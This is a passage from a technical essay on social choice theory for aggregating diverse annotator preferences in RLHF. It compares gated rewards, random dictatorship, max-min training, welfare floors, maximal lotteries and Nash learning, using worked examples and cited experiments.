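The theory also assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences, so it counts every split vote as disagreement. In the colour example with both scales at 1, all five annotators prefer red to green, but 27% of their votes go to green by mistake. A perfectly calibrated ensemble must then give 27% of its weight to rewards that rank green above red, even though no annotator does. A gated choice probability can account for those votes as noise if the groups are identified correctly.

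Another theorem limits the weight on rewards that disagree with annotators unusually often. A reward's score is how often it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. For any number c of at least 2, a reward is an outlier if its score exceeds c times the lowest achievable score plus (c + 1)√ε. Outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the weight, and removing them raises the calibration error to at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))². This guarantees little on contested questions. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, the majority option received 63% of the votes on average, so even the best reward disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. With c = 3, the threshold is above 100%, so no reward can be an outlier, and with c = 2, the bound allows outliers to hold all the weight.

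The scale of each reward matters again when developers train a language model on it. If the trained model has to choose between a and b, it picks a with probability σ(β(r(a) − r(b)) + ln(π_base(a)/π_base(b))). Hard votes approximate this only when β is large. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.5 and a base model that favours neither answer, the trained model picks the higher-reward answer 62% of the time, while the calibration formula counts a full vote for it.

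Even perfect calibration does not determine how often each answer ranks first, so it leaves the final outcome open, a limit Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the possible answers are red, green and blue. One ensemble gives half its weight to the ranking red, green, blue and half to the reverse, while another spreads its weight equally over all six rankings. Both ensembles split every pair evenly, so both are perfectly calibrated to a population that does the same. If a chatbot picks one reward at random according to the weights and gives that reward's top answer, it never answers green with the first ensemble but answers green a third of the time with the second.

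## Giving the decision to one group

Adding rewards and averaging probabilities give every group some influence on every prompt. A gate can instead let a single group decide each prompt. It might choose the group with the highest weight, draw one at random using the weights as probabilities, or choose the group that is worst off.

### Following the highest weight

Top-1 routing scores every answer using only the reward of the highest-weighted component, as DMoERM does with tasks. If the components are groups of people, the highest-weighted group is a dictator on that prompt. In the colour example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, group 2 decides and blue wins. If the gate gives group 1 the larger weight, red wins.

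This rule uses only the order of the answers within one reward, so reward scales no longer matter. If the choice of group doesn't depend on the rankings, the order of red and blue depends only on how the chosen group compares those two. The rule therefore satisfies Arrow's form of independence, along with unanimity and neutrality among the groups. By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship can combine independence with unanimity. The rule violates anonymity. It also violates Condorcet consistency, because red wins under group 1 even though blue is the Condorcet winner.

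Reinforcement can fail when there are three or more groups, even if the weights are label shares. Suppose groups A and B both rank red first and group C ranks blue first.

| Data | A's share | B's share | C's share | Group chosen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 45% | 15% | 40% | A | Red |
| Autumn | 15% | 45% | 40% | B | Red |
| Combined, equal batches | 30% | 30% | 40% | C | Blue |

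The groups that prefer red provide 60% of the labels throughout, but they split that share between them, as similar candidates split the vote under plurality rule.

Different prompts can also have different dictators, so the two-prompt failure recurs. In that example, the gate gave weight 0.9 to whichever group the alternative helped, so top-1 routing picks the alternative on both prompts and leaves each group with −2. Letting one group decide every prompt would avoid this, as Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem implies, but few people would accept that as a remedy.

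Under top-1 routing, a tiny change in the gate can also reverse the trained model's behaviour. With both reward scales at 3, group 1 prefers red to blue by 6, and group 2 prefers blue to red by 3. Suppose group 1's weight rises from 0.499 to 0.501, β is 1 and the starting model favours neither colour. The chance of red rather than blue rises from 0.05 to 0.998 under top-1 routing, but only from 0.816 to 0.819 under the gated reward. A slightly reworded prompt could change a gate's weights by that much. The risk is greatest when the weights are nearly equal, as in the audit of MiCRo, because top-1 routing would give one group complete control based on a difference too small to mean anything.

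### Drawing a group by lot

If the gate picks one group at random, using the gate's weights as probabilities, and returns that group's favourite answer, the rule is a random dictatorship. In the colour example, it answers red 40% of the time, blue 60% and green never. Removing green doesn't change these probabilities, and if blue were split into four wordings, their total probability would still be 60%.

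Sampling from a mixture of group policies, as in MoE-DPO, works the same way, except that each policy can give an answer other than its group's favourite. With reward scales of 2 and 3, β = 1 and a uniform starting model, the mixture gives red 37.5%, green 4.8% and blue 57.7%. Green appears even though everyone prefers red to it. Because β multiplies the reward in the formula for the trained model, raising β concentrates each policy on its group's favourite answer, and the mixture approaches an exact random dictatorship.

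The main argument for drawing lots is that it gives voters no reason to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that take strict rankings and give each alternative a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter, whatever their utilities, can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery with fixed probabilities over simpler rules, in each of which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed alternatives can win. For instance, drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is strategyproof, but it can pick an alternative that everyone ranks below one that wasn't drawn. With at least three alternatives, the only strategyproof rules that never pick an alternative everyone ranks below another are random dictatorships.

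The reason honesty pays is visible in one line. If the lottery picks voter i with probability λ_i, that voter's expected utility is

λ_i u_i(i's reported favourite) + Σ λ_j u_i(j's reported favourite), summed over the other voters j

Voter i controls only the first term, and naming their true favourite maximises it. When the voters are groups, this means that a group acting as a unit cannot gain by misreporting its favourite. Members of a mixed group can still manipulate the reward that represents them, because it is fitted to their pooled preferences.

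Gibbard called the surviving rules "grossly defective". A random dictatorship never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Gibbard also showed that if a strategyproof rule must never return a lottery that everyone would exchange for another, a single voter must dictate. In the two-prompt example, suppose each group is equally likely to decide. On each prompt, the group that gains picks the alternative and the other group picks the neutral answer, so the alternative comes up half the time. Each group expects a total of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so both would prefer the neutral answer every time.

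Ties cause further trouble, and they are common when a list contains paraphrases. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, start from the equal-chance draw, the only anonymous rule that passes Gibbard's tests for strict rankings. They prove that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no extension of this rule to ballots with ties can treat voters alike, treat alternatives alike, avoid lotteries that everyone would exchange for another, and remain strategyproof. The usual extension lets a second randomly chosen voter break the first one's ties, a third break any that remain, and so on. It is strategyproof, but in one of their examples it gives four alternatives probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, although all four voters would be better off with a coin toss between the first two.

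### The lottery inside pooled fitting

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled votes already acts, in terms of welfare, like a lottery over annotators. In their setting, a deployed model repeatedly chooses between two answers. Let α be the difference between the answers' features, and suppose that person n's utility gap is linear in those features, θ_n · α. The model has its own parameters θ and picks the first answer with probability σ(θ · α). Person n's average gain over a coin toss is then

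U_n = E[(θ_n · α)(σ(θ · α) − 1/2)]

Let μ be the share of labels that favour the first answer on a given query. At the optimum of pooled fitting, the derivative of the loss is zero:

E[(σ(θ · α) − μ) α] = 0

Multiplying this equation by θ_n shows that replacing σ(θ · α) with μ leaves U_n unchanged. Each person's expected welfare is therefore the same as if the system answered each query by drawing one of that query's labels at random and following it. The result requires utilities to be linear in the model's features and queries to have the same distribution in training and deployment.

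In the colour example, suppose each colour has its own feature, the three pairs are equally common, and the five annotators vote without error and have utilities with a scale of 1. The table shows how often each method picks the first colour of a pair, and each group's total gain over a coin toss across the three pairs.

| Method | Red over green | Red over blue | Green over blue | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
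|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw an annotator | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Follow the pooled model's probabilities | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always pick the higher pooled reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first two methods differ on every pair but give each group the same total, because the pooled model predicts the correct number of wins for each colour. The third method uses the same rewards but gives different totals. The equivalence therefore applies to a model that samples its choices from the fitted probabilities. Optimising strongly for the reward moves the system from the lottery towards picking the Borda winner.

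Under the equivalence, a group's chance of deciding a prompt is its share of the labels on that prompt. Whoever assigns prompts to annotators has therefore set a gate, perhaps without knowing it. If annotators vote without error and each group's label share is the same on every prompt, the result has the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship. If the shares vary across prompts, they can lower expected welfare as much as a varying gate can. In the two-prompt example, suppose each group supplies 90% of the labels on the prompt where the alternative helps it. The alternative is then chosen 90% of the time on each prompt, and each group's expected total is 0.9 × (1 − 3) = −1.8, compared with −1 under equal shares.

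Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship does not require a separate model for each person. A single set of parameters can give each person the expected welfare they would get under a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes, because the model's own randomness replaces the random choice of a dictator.

### How much welfare the draw loses

In the worst case, a random dictatorship loses almost all the welfare that the best policy could achieve. This happens when a few people care intensely about something on which most people lean slightly the other way. Suppose nine people gain 1 each from an answer, a tenth person loses 10, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The answer lowers total welfare by 1, but a random dictatorship selects it 90% of the time, so total welfare averages −0.9, compared with −0.5 for a coin toss between the two options.

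Other rules that use only rankings have similar worst cases. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, without assumptions about utilities, no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable welfare.

To measure how much is lost in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a linear utility to each participant's choices in four datasets, then compared an equal-chance draw with the policy that maximises average utility. One dataset, Community Alignment, records 2,387 annotators' choices between language-model answers. The majority margin in the table is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, averaged over questions.

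| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are far from the worst case and smaller where people agree more, though a loss of a quarter on language-model answers is substantial. At high choice precision, the draw also spread welfare more evenly across people than the other methods did. But the utilities are Bradley-Terry fits, so the benchmark gives more influence to people who choose consistently. If consistency is a poor measure of how much people care, the true loss could be larger or smaller. The linear form seems less of a concern, because adding squared features clearly improved the fit only for kidney allocation, and ignoring those terms when choosing a policy reduced welfare by at most 4% in any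 dataset.

### Learned weights reward misreporting

Random draws guarantee honest voting only if the designer fixes the probabilities before anyone votes. A learned gate sets them from the same votes it is meant to weigh, so annotators can gain by changing their votes even when the final step is a random draw.

Consider exaggeration. Suppose developers fitted the group rewards earlier, both with scale 1, and now refit only the gate's weights to new votes on red against blue by mixture likelihood. Honest members of groups 1 and 2 pick red with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.269, and the gate learns the label shares of 0.4 and 0.6. If group 1's members always pick red, the share of votes for red rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.561. The gate now matches the votes by setting

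0.881g + 0.269(1 − g) = 0.561

which gives g = 0.48. Group 1's chance of deciding has risen by a fifth, although its members' preferences and number are unchanged.

Annotators may also gain by joining another group. Suppose the gate picks one of the two colour groups with equal probability and then draws a member of that group, so red and blue each have a chance of one half. If one blue supporter registers with group 1, that group has two red supporters and one blue supporter, while group 2 still has only blue supporters. Blue's chance rises to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 = 2/3, even though everyone votes truthfully. Weighting the groups by headcount removes the gain, since every annotator then has a one-fifth chance of being drawn wherever they register. Weighting by headcount does not help if the gate infers groups from votes, because annotators can then change groups by voting differently.

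Pooled fitting has a milder version of the same problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when labels are noisy, an annotator always gains by choosing more consistently than their true preferences imply. This gain is bounded, unlike in a gated sum.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what a training method can achieve if annotators act strategically. They show that one annotator can ruin a method that maximises the sum of estimated rewards. In their construction, the annotator claims to care enormously about a feature nobody values, which steers the policy to an answer with that feature. They also use Gibbard's theorem to prove that any exactly strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best total welfare in the worst case.

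An equal-chance random dictatorship reaches that limit when utilities are never negative. Each annotator i decides with probability 1/k and then gets at least as much utility from the chosen answer as from any other answer y. The expected total is therefore at least (1/k) Σ u_i(y) for every y, including the best one. This guarantee does not apply to the example with nine mild gains and one severe loss, because the loss is a negative utility.

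To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept approximate strategyproofness. Their method fits a linear reward to each annotator separately and takes the median weight on each feature, so someone above the median gains nothing by reporting a larger weight. To allow for estimation error, it picks the policy with the highest worst-case median reward across all sets of weights consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator, provided that each annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well.

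The guarantee assumes that a policy can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. This is unlikely for text, where a more detailed answer is usually also longer. The paper's result that welfare approaches the optimum also assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many annotators. That is reasonable for roughly symmetric preferences. But if 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 10, the median stays at −1 and the average at 3.4, however many annotators there are. The median then follows the majority whether the minority is exaggerating or really does care that much.

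### Following the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to maximise the average reward of the group whose average is lowest, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It first infers the groups by assigning each annotator to the group whose reward best fits their choices, refitting the rewards, and repeating. At each training step, it measures every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest, so one group has all the weight in that step.

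Chakraborty and colleagues are motivated by a theorem about fitting one reward to everyone. It compares how well a group does under the pooled policy with how well it would do under a policy trained for it alone. The difference is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose most. They call this an impossibility result, but no single policy can be best for every group when groups want different things. That includes the max-min policy, which only distributes the gaps differently.

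The experiments, from early 2024, used small models by current standards. In the first, GPT-2 completed film reviews for an 80% majority that wanted positive sentiment and a 20% minority that wanted brevity. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were positive and short. This case was easy because each group was almost indifferent to what the other wanted.

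The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. A single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio between the two simulated groups rose to ten to one. The inference step had assigned every simulated user to the correct group by its fourth round. GPT-4 then judged, according to each group's preferences, how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. The table gives the results for three pairs of groups. Where the sizes differ, the first group in the pair is the majority.

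| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minority did badly under a single reward fitted to lopsided data. But the max-min method learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where most gains are under three points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so the standard error is about seven points. The results support protecting minorities from lopsided data more clearly than they support the max-min rule.

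Max-min treats groups equally whatever their size. Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the result, but a group of one person gets the same protection as a group of a million. If every group strictly prefers one answer, that answer has the higher minimum, so max-min satisfies this form of unanimity. If the worst-off group is indifferent, however, max-min may not favor an answer that is better for every other group.

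Chakraborty and colleagues average over prompts before finding the lowest-scoring group, and this order also affects which answers are chosen. Suppose an alternative gives group A 3 and group B −1 on one prompt, and the reverse on another, while the neutral answer gives both groups 0. A gate that maximized the lowest group's score on each prompt separately would choose the neutral answer twice, giving each group a total of 0. Choosing the alternative both times would give each group a total of 2.

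An annotator can gain by misreporting here as well. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, answer a is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. Max-min picks a. If the first annotator's choices imply that a is worth 0 to them, the lowest reported value is 0 for a and 3/8 for b. Max-min then picks b, and the first annotator gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. If the policy could randomise, the same misreport would make it give b with probability 4/7, and the first annotator would still gain.

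### A minimum needs a common zero

The greatest difficulty with max-min comes from the additive constants that comparisons leave undetermined. They are harmless in a weighted sum, but a minimum compares one group's level with another's. With both scales at 3, the colours have these rewards:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Minimum | Group 2 after subtracting 10 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
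| Red | 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Green | 0 | −3 | −3 | −13 | −13 |
| Blue | −3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −7 |

Red wins at first. Subtracting 10 from all of group 2's rewards doesn't change its choice probabilities, but it makes blue win. Group 2 now looks worst off under every outcome, so the rule picks the outcome that group 2 likes best.

Randomising makes the dependence smoother without removing it. If the model answers blue with probability p and red otherwise, group 1's average reward is 3 − 6p and group 2's is 3p. The minimum is highest when these are equal, at p = 1/3, where each group gets 1. After subtracting a constant c from group 2's rewards, the balance moves to 3 − 6p = 3p − c, so

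p = (3 + c)/9

As c increases from −3 to 6, blue's share increases from 0 to 1, so an arbitrary constant can produce any mixture of red and blue.

One remedy is to measure each group's reward relative to a reference answer, which cancels the constants but makes the winner depend on the reference. If green is the reference, red gives both groups 3 and blue gives group 1 −3, so red wins. If blue is the reference, blue gives both groups 0 and red gives group 2 −3, so blue wins. More generally, a reference always wins if no other answer or lottery is better for everyone, because any departure from it then puts some group below zero. That may suit a safe default, but it breaks neutrality. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a coin toss between the two available answers as the reference, which favours neither.

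Normalization sets a common scale as well as a common zero. If each group's rewards run from 0 to 1, the best mixture again gives blue a third of the time, and each group's expected reward is 2/3. As with rescaled sums, removing a losing answer can change the outcome. Without green, the best mixture gives blue half the time.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead compares the deployed policy with the best fixed lottery for each group. It divides the group's welfare under that lottery by its welfare under the policy, so a ratio of 1 means the policy does as well for the group as the lottery, and a higher ratio means it does worse. The zero point of the welfare scale comes from ratings rather than comparisons. In tests on held-out data, the paper's method for serving several groups had the lowest estimated ratio in every selected group. The alternatives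 included a version fitted to the whole population and a method that finds a maximal lottery. The researchers disclose that they had prior exposure to one dataset, so the evidence from it is weaker.

### Floors on each group's welfare

A less drastic way to protect groups is to maximise a weighted sum while guaranteeing each group a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting policy also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which group k's weight is w_k + η_k instead of w_k, where η_k is zero unless the group would fall below its minimum without extra weight.

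To illustrate this with the colours, we can use scales of 3 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6. We measure each group's rewards from its average over the three colours, which is already zero for both groups.

| Floor for both groups | Chance of blue | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

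With a floor of 0, maximising the weighted sum still gives red. With a floor of 0.5, the policy must choose blue at least a sixth of the time for group 2 to reach it. A mixture of red and blue can maximise a weighted sum only if the two tie, so the new weights must satisfy 0.4 × 6 = (0.6 + η) × 3. This gives η = 0.2, which raises group 2's effective weight from 0.6 to 0.8. Each unit added to the floor lowers the original weighted sum by η, or 0.2. The highest floor that both groups can reach is 1, and at that floor the policy is the max-min mixture.

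A floor also needs a zero point, but it can avoid the problem of scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting each person's floor as a share of their own best case, for example so that nobody loses more than 5% of the most they could gain over a coin toss. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten then multiplies both their welfare and their floor by ten. Their reward scale still affects the weighted sum being maximised, so floors limit the harm from bad scales but don't correct them.

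On Community Alignment, maximising average utility, pooled fitting and the random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Floors removed losses beyond the chosen level, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of this drop came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. Whether the floors are worth the drop depends partly on whether those annotators have unusual needs or just unusual fitted rewards, and their comparisons alone may not be enough to tell.

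## Maximal lotteries compared with a gated reward

A gated reward settles disagreements by scoring every answer, whereas a maximal lottery uses only majority margins. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed and studied them in more detail in 1984.

### A game on majority margins

Write M(a,b) for the majority margin of answer a over answer b. Two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice. If the first names a and the second names b, the second pays the first M(a,b), or receives the money if the margin is negative. If the players randomise, using distributions p and q, the first player's average gain is

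Σ p(a) M(a,b) q(b), summed over all pairs

A maximal lottery is a p for which this is never negative for any q. Checking p against each single answer is enough, because the result for any q is an average of those cases. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a p exists, and p is unique whenever an odd number of voters submit strict rankings.

In the colour example with both scales at 3 and label shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the margins are as follows.

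| | Against red | Against green | Against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.905 | −0.145 |
| Green | −0.905 | 0 | −0.235 |
| Blue | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0 |

Blue's row has no negative entries, so a player who always names blue never loses on average. A player who names red with probability r and green with probability g gets an average of −0.145r − 0.235g against blue, which is negative unless r and g are both zero. The maximal lottery therefore gives blue probability one. The same argument gives probability one to any Condorcet winner. The gated reward with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 ranks red first, by 1.2 to 0.6.

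In the symmetric cycle from the three equally weighted groups, red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by a margin of 0.27. Against red, a lottery gains 0.27 when it draws green and loses 0.27 when it draws blue, so it needs p(green) ≥ p(blue) to avoid losing on average. Similarly, it needs p(red) ≥ p(green) against blue and p(blue) ≥ p(red) against green. All three conditions hold only if each colour has probability 1/3.

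If the margins in a three-way cycle differ, setting the same three expressions to zero makes each answer's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. An answer's own victories therefore don't raise its probability directly, which leads to a problem discussed below.

### The axioms and their domains

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency, the weaker form of reinforcement, and composition-consistency, which strengthens independence of clones. Under composition-consistency, a set of clones must together receive the probability that one of them would receive alone, and must divide it as the rule would if only the clones were on the list. For example, if the cycle contains two wordings of red and 60% of annotators prefer the first, red still gets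 a third of the probability, and all of it goes to the first wording.

The theorem covers voters with strict rankings and an unlimited supply of possible answers. It considers only rules that respond continuously to the shares of voters holding each ranking, almost always return a single lottery, and follow a lone voter's preference between two answers. Brandl and Brandt extended the result to finite electorates in their 2026 note. They showed that in this setting, if only a fixed, finite number of answers could ever exist, other rules can also satisfy both axioms, although any lotteries they choose remain approximately maximal. Maximal lotteries satisfy the axioms on short lists too, so only the uniqueness claim needs the unlimited supply.

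Maximal lotteries also satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Condorcet consistency. They violate full reinforcement, but only when there are ties. For example, an electorate with the symmetric cycle and another with every ranking reversed both choose the lottery that gives each of the three alternatives probability 1/3. Merging the two electorates makes every margin zero, so every lottery is maximal.

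Maximal lotteries satisfy a strong form of unanimity. An answer that everyone ranks below another gets probability zero, and no other lottery is better for everyone under all utilities that fit their rankings. However, this guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. In the earlier example with three groups and three prompts, the neutral answer gives every group 0, while the alternative gives two groups 1 and the third −3, with a different group getting −3 on each prompt. If each group supplies a third of the labels and follows Bradley-Terry, the alternative wins 50.3% of the votes on each prompt, so the maximal lottery always picks it and every group ends with a total of −1. A gated sum with fixed equal weights picks the neutral answer each time, which leaves every group at 0.

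### Is it the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that satisfies the main requirements of Arrow's theorem. The result they cite, from Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), supports a narrower claim.

That theorem concerns rules that compare lotteries rather than answers. The collective comparison must be continuous and respect mixtures of lotteries, but it doesn't have to be transitive, as it does in Arrow's theorem. Independence means that the collective comparison of lotteries over a subset of answers depends only on how individuals compare lotteries over that subset. Only one rule meets these conditions and also satisfies unanimity and anonymity. It prefers whichever lottery has a positive expected majority margin over the other, and the lottery it ranks best is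 the maximal lottery.

The theorem also requires each person to compare two lotteries by drawing one answer from each and to prefer the lottery more likely to return the better answer. Someone who ranks red over green over blue must then prefer a lottery with a two-thirds chance of red and a one-third chance of blue to the certainty of green. This holds even if that person's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, which give the lottery an expected utility of only 0.67, compared with 0.9 for green. If individuals and the collective must instead maximise expected utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem, an anonymous rule of this kind exists only when every voter sorts the answers into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With four or more answers, that rule is approval voting.

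The word "only" needs these qualifications because of random dictatorship. If each voter is equally likely to be drawn, this rule treats voters alike, never picks an answer that everyone ranks below another, and chooses from any list using only the rankings of the answers on it. It falls outside the theorem because no collective comparison of the required kind can single out a 40:60 mix of red and blue. With two answers, such a comparison either always favours more of one answer or is indifferent between all mixes.

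This form of independence also does not keep probabilities stable. Removing green from the symmetric cycle raises red's probability from 1/3 to 1, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

### More support can lower an answer's chances

Brandl and Brandt's 2017 paper includes an example in which 100 delegates choose among four budgets.

| Delegates | Ranking, best first |
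|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

Budget A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses heavily to A and C and gets probability zero. The rule for three-way cycles gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3.

If the 20 delegates in the second row move A above B, A's lead over B grows to 80 and the other margins in the cycle stay the same. The probabilities of A, B and C become 1/10, 1/10 and 8/10, so A has gained support but lost probability. This happens because B is the only budget that beats C, so weakening B helps C, which beats A. Maximal lotteries therefore violate monotonicity, if that means that raising an answer in some rankings never lowers its probability. The set of answers with positive probability does satisfy a monotonicity condition, which Laslier used in 2000 to characterise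 that set. For given group rewards and fixed weights, a gated reward avoids this failure, because raising an answer's reward in one group always raises its total.

In the same profile, a delegate can gain by misreporting their preferences. Starting from the new rankings, suppose one delegate whose true ranking is A, B, C, D reports B above A. A's lead over B falls to 78, and C's probability falls from 0.800 to 78/98, or 0.796, with the difference going to A and B. The delegate prefers both to C, so they gain whatever their exact utilities are. Gibbard's theorem implies that some manipulation of this kind must be possible, since a maximal lottery is not a random dictatorship. But Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when a strict Condorcet winner exists.

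A further weakness, which Halpern and colleagues note, is that near-copies of an answer can change a maximal lottery however close the copies are, although exact clones can't. Suppose blue beats red by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always answers blue. Someone then adds a second wording of red. Most annotators slightly prefer it to the first wording, and two in a thousand rank it above blue but rank the first wording below blue. The second wording therefore beats blue by 50.1% to 49.9% and takes all the probability. This reversal can happen however similar the two wordings are, if the contest between blue and red is close enough.

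### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning trains a language model to play the game on margins. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that annotators prefer an answer drawn from model π to one drawn from model π′. The method looks for the π that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Developers approximate this π by self-play. With a finite list of answers and one prompt, the preference probability is

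P(π ≻ π′) = 1/2 + 1/2 Σ π(a) M(a,b) π′(b)

Adding 1/2 and halving do not change which π is best, so the solution is a maximal lottery. If the model can choose its distribution freely on every prompt, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that indifferent annotators do not change the solution if they choose at random, because their votes then cancel on average.

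Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_base)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Against a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same closed form as training on a reward, with the win rate as the reward and 1/τ in place of β. At equilibrium the model faces itself, so

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

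The regularised method therefore behaves like training on a Borda score, except that each answer is compared with answers from the model being trained instead of answers from the dataset. Once the model stops producing a losing answer, that answer no longer affects the comparison.

Regularisation also makes the method lose Condorcet consistency. With only red and blue on the list and both scales at 3, blue's win rate is 0.0725 higher than red's against any mixture of the two, so training multiplies blue's odds by e^(0.0725/τ). At τ = 0.1 this factor is 2.06, so a starting model that outputs blue 10% of the time ends at only 19%, although blue is the Condorcet winner. With green back on the list and a uniform start, solving the equilibrium condition numerically gives red 35%, green 4.5% and blue 60% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, blue gets 99.9%.

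### Three experiments with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one voter at random and recording which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy by standard RLHF, with a fitted reward model, and another by Self-Play Preference Optimization, a form of Nash learning. They did not penalize either copy for moving away from the starting model.

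| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Green, always | About 33% each |

Each outcome matches the theory. In the cycle, pooled fitting gives all three colours equal rewards in expectation, so chance differences in training made green win.

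The setting was easy for self-play because it took the vote shares for each pair of colours directly from the dataset and did not have to predict preferences between answers that nobody had compared. The researchers also made a tenth of each self-play batch a uniform sample of the three colour words. The results show that training can reach the predicted lottery when there are three possible answers, but they are little evidence about open-ended text. The middle row is a weak test of independence, since blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, and removing a colour from the cycle would have changed the self-play result too.

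### When a gate gives the same result

If a gate averages the group models' choice probabilities and a Nash step is then applied, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, provided that the gate's weights equal the groups' shares of the labels and each group model reproduces its members' votes.

No other weights guarantee this. Suppose group 1's weight differs from its label share, and let w be a number between the two. Let group 1 prefer a to b with probability 1/2 + (1 − w)d and every other group with probability 1/2 − wd, for some small positive d. If group 1 has weight u, the average probability of preferring a is

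1/2 + d(u − w)

This is above one half when u is greater than w and below it when u is smaller, so the gate and the pooled votes choose different answers. The results may still coincide. For instance, if the colour groups vote without error, blue gets probability one whenever the weight on group 2 is above one half.

With other weights, the result is a weighted maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt's 2017 theorem also shows that, without anonymity, every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence adds up the individuals' pairwise preferences with fixed weights. A gate with fixed positive weights therefore lacks anonymity but keeps the other two properties. The theorem does not cover a gate that learns its weights from the votes, because a change in how annotators compare red with green could shift the weights and reverse the order of red and blue.

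A gated reward follows a different rule from maximal lotteries but can pick the same answer. Let the weights equal the label shares, and let M be the largest reward gap that any group has between two answers. By the bound from the comparison of averaging and adding, an answer whose gated reward exceeds every other answer's by more than M³/12 wins a majority of votes against each of them. That makes it the Condorcet winner, which the maximal lottery always picks. The required lead is 0.083 for M = 1, but for M = 6, as in the colour example with scales of 3, it is 18, which no answer can reach.

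The two methods also agree on a Condorcet winner if every group has a reward gap of the same size, d, between that answer and each rival. When groups with total weight W prefer the answer to a rival, its lead is d(2W − 1) in gated reward and (2σ(d) − 1)(2W − 1) in votes, and these have the same sign.

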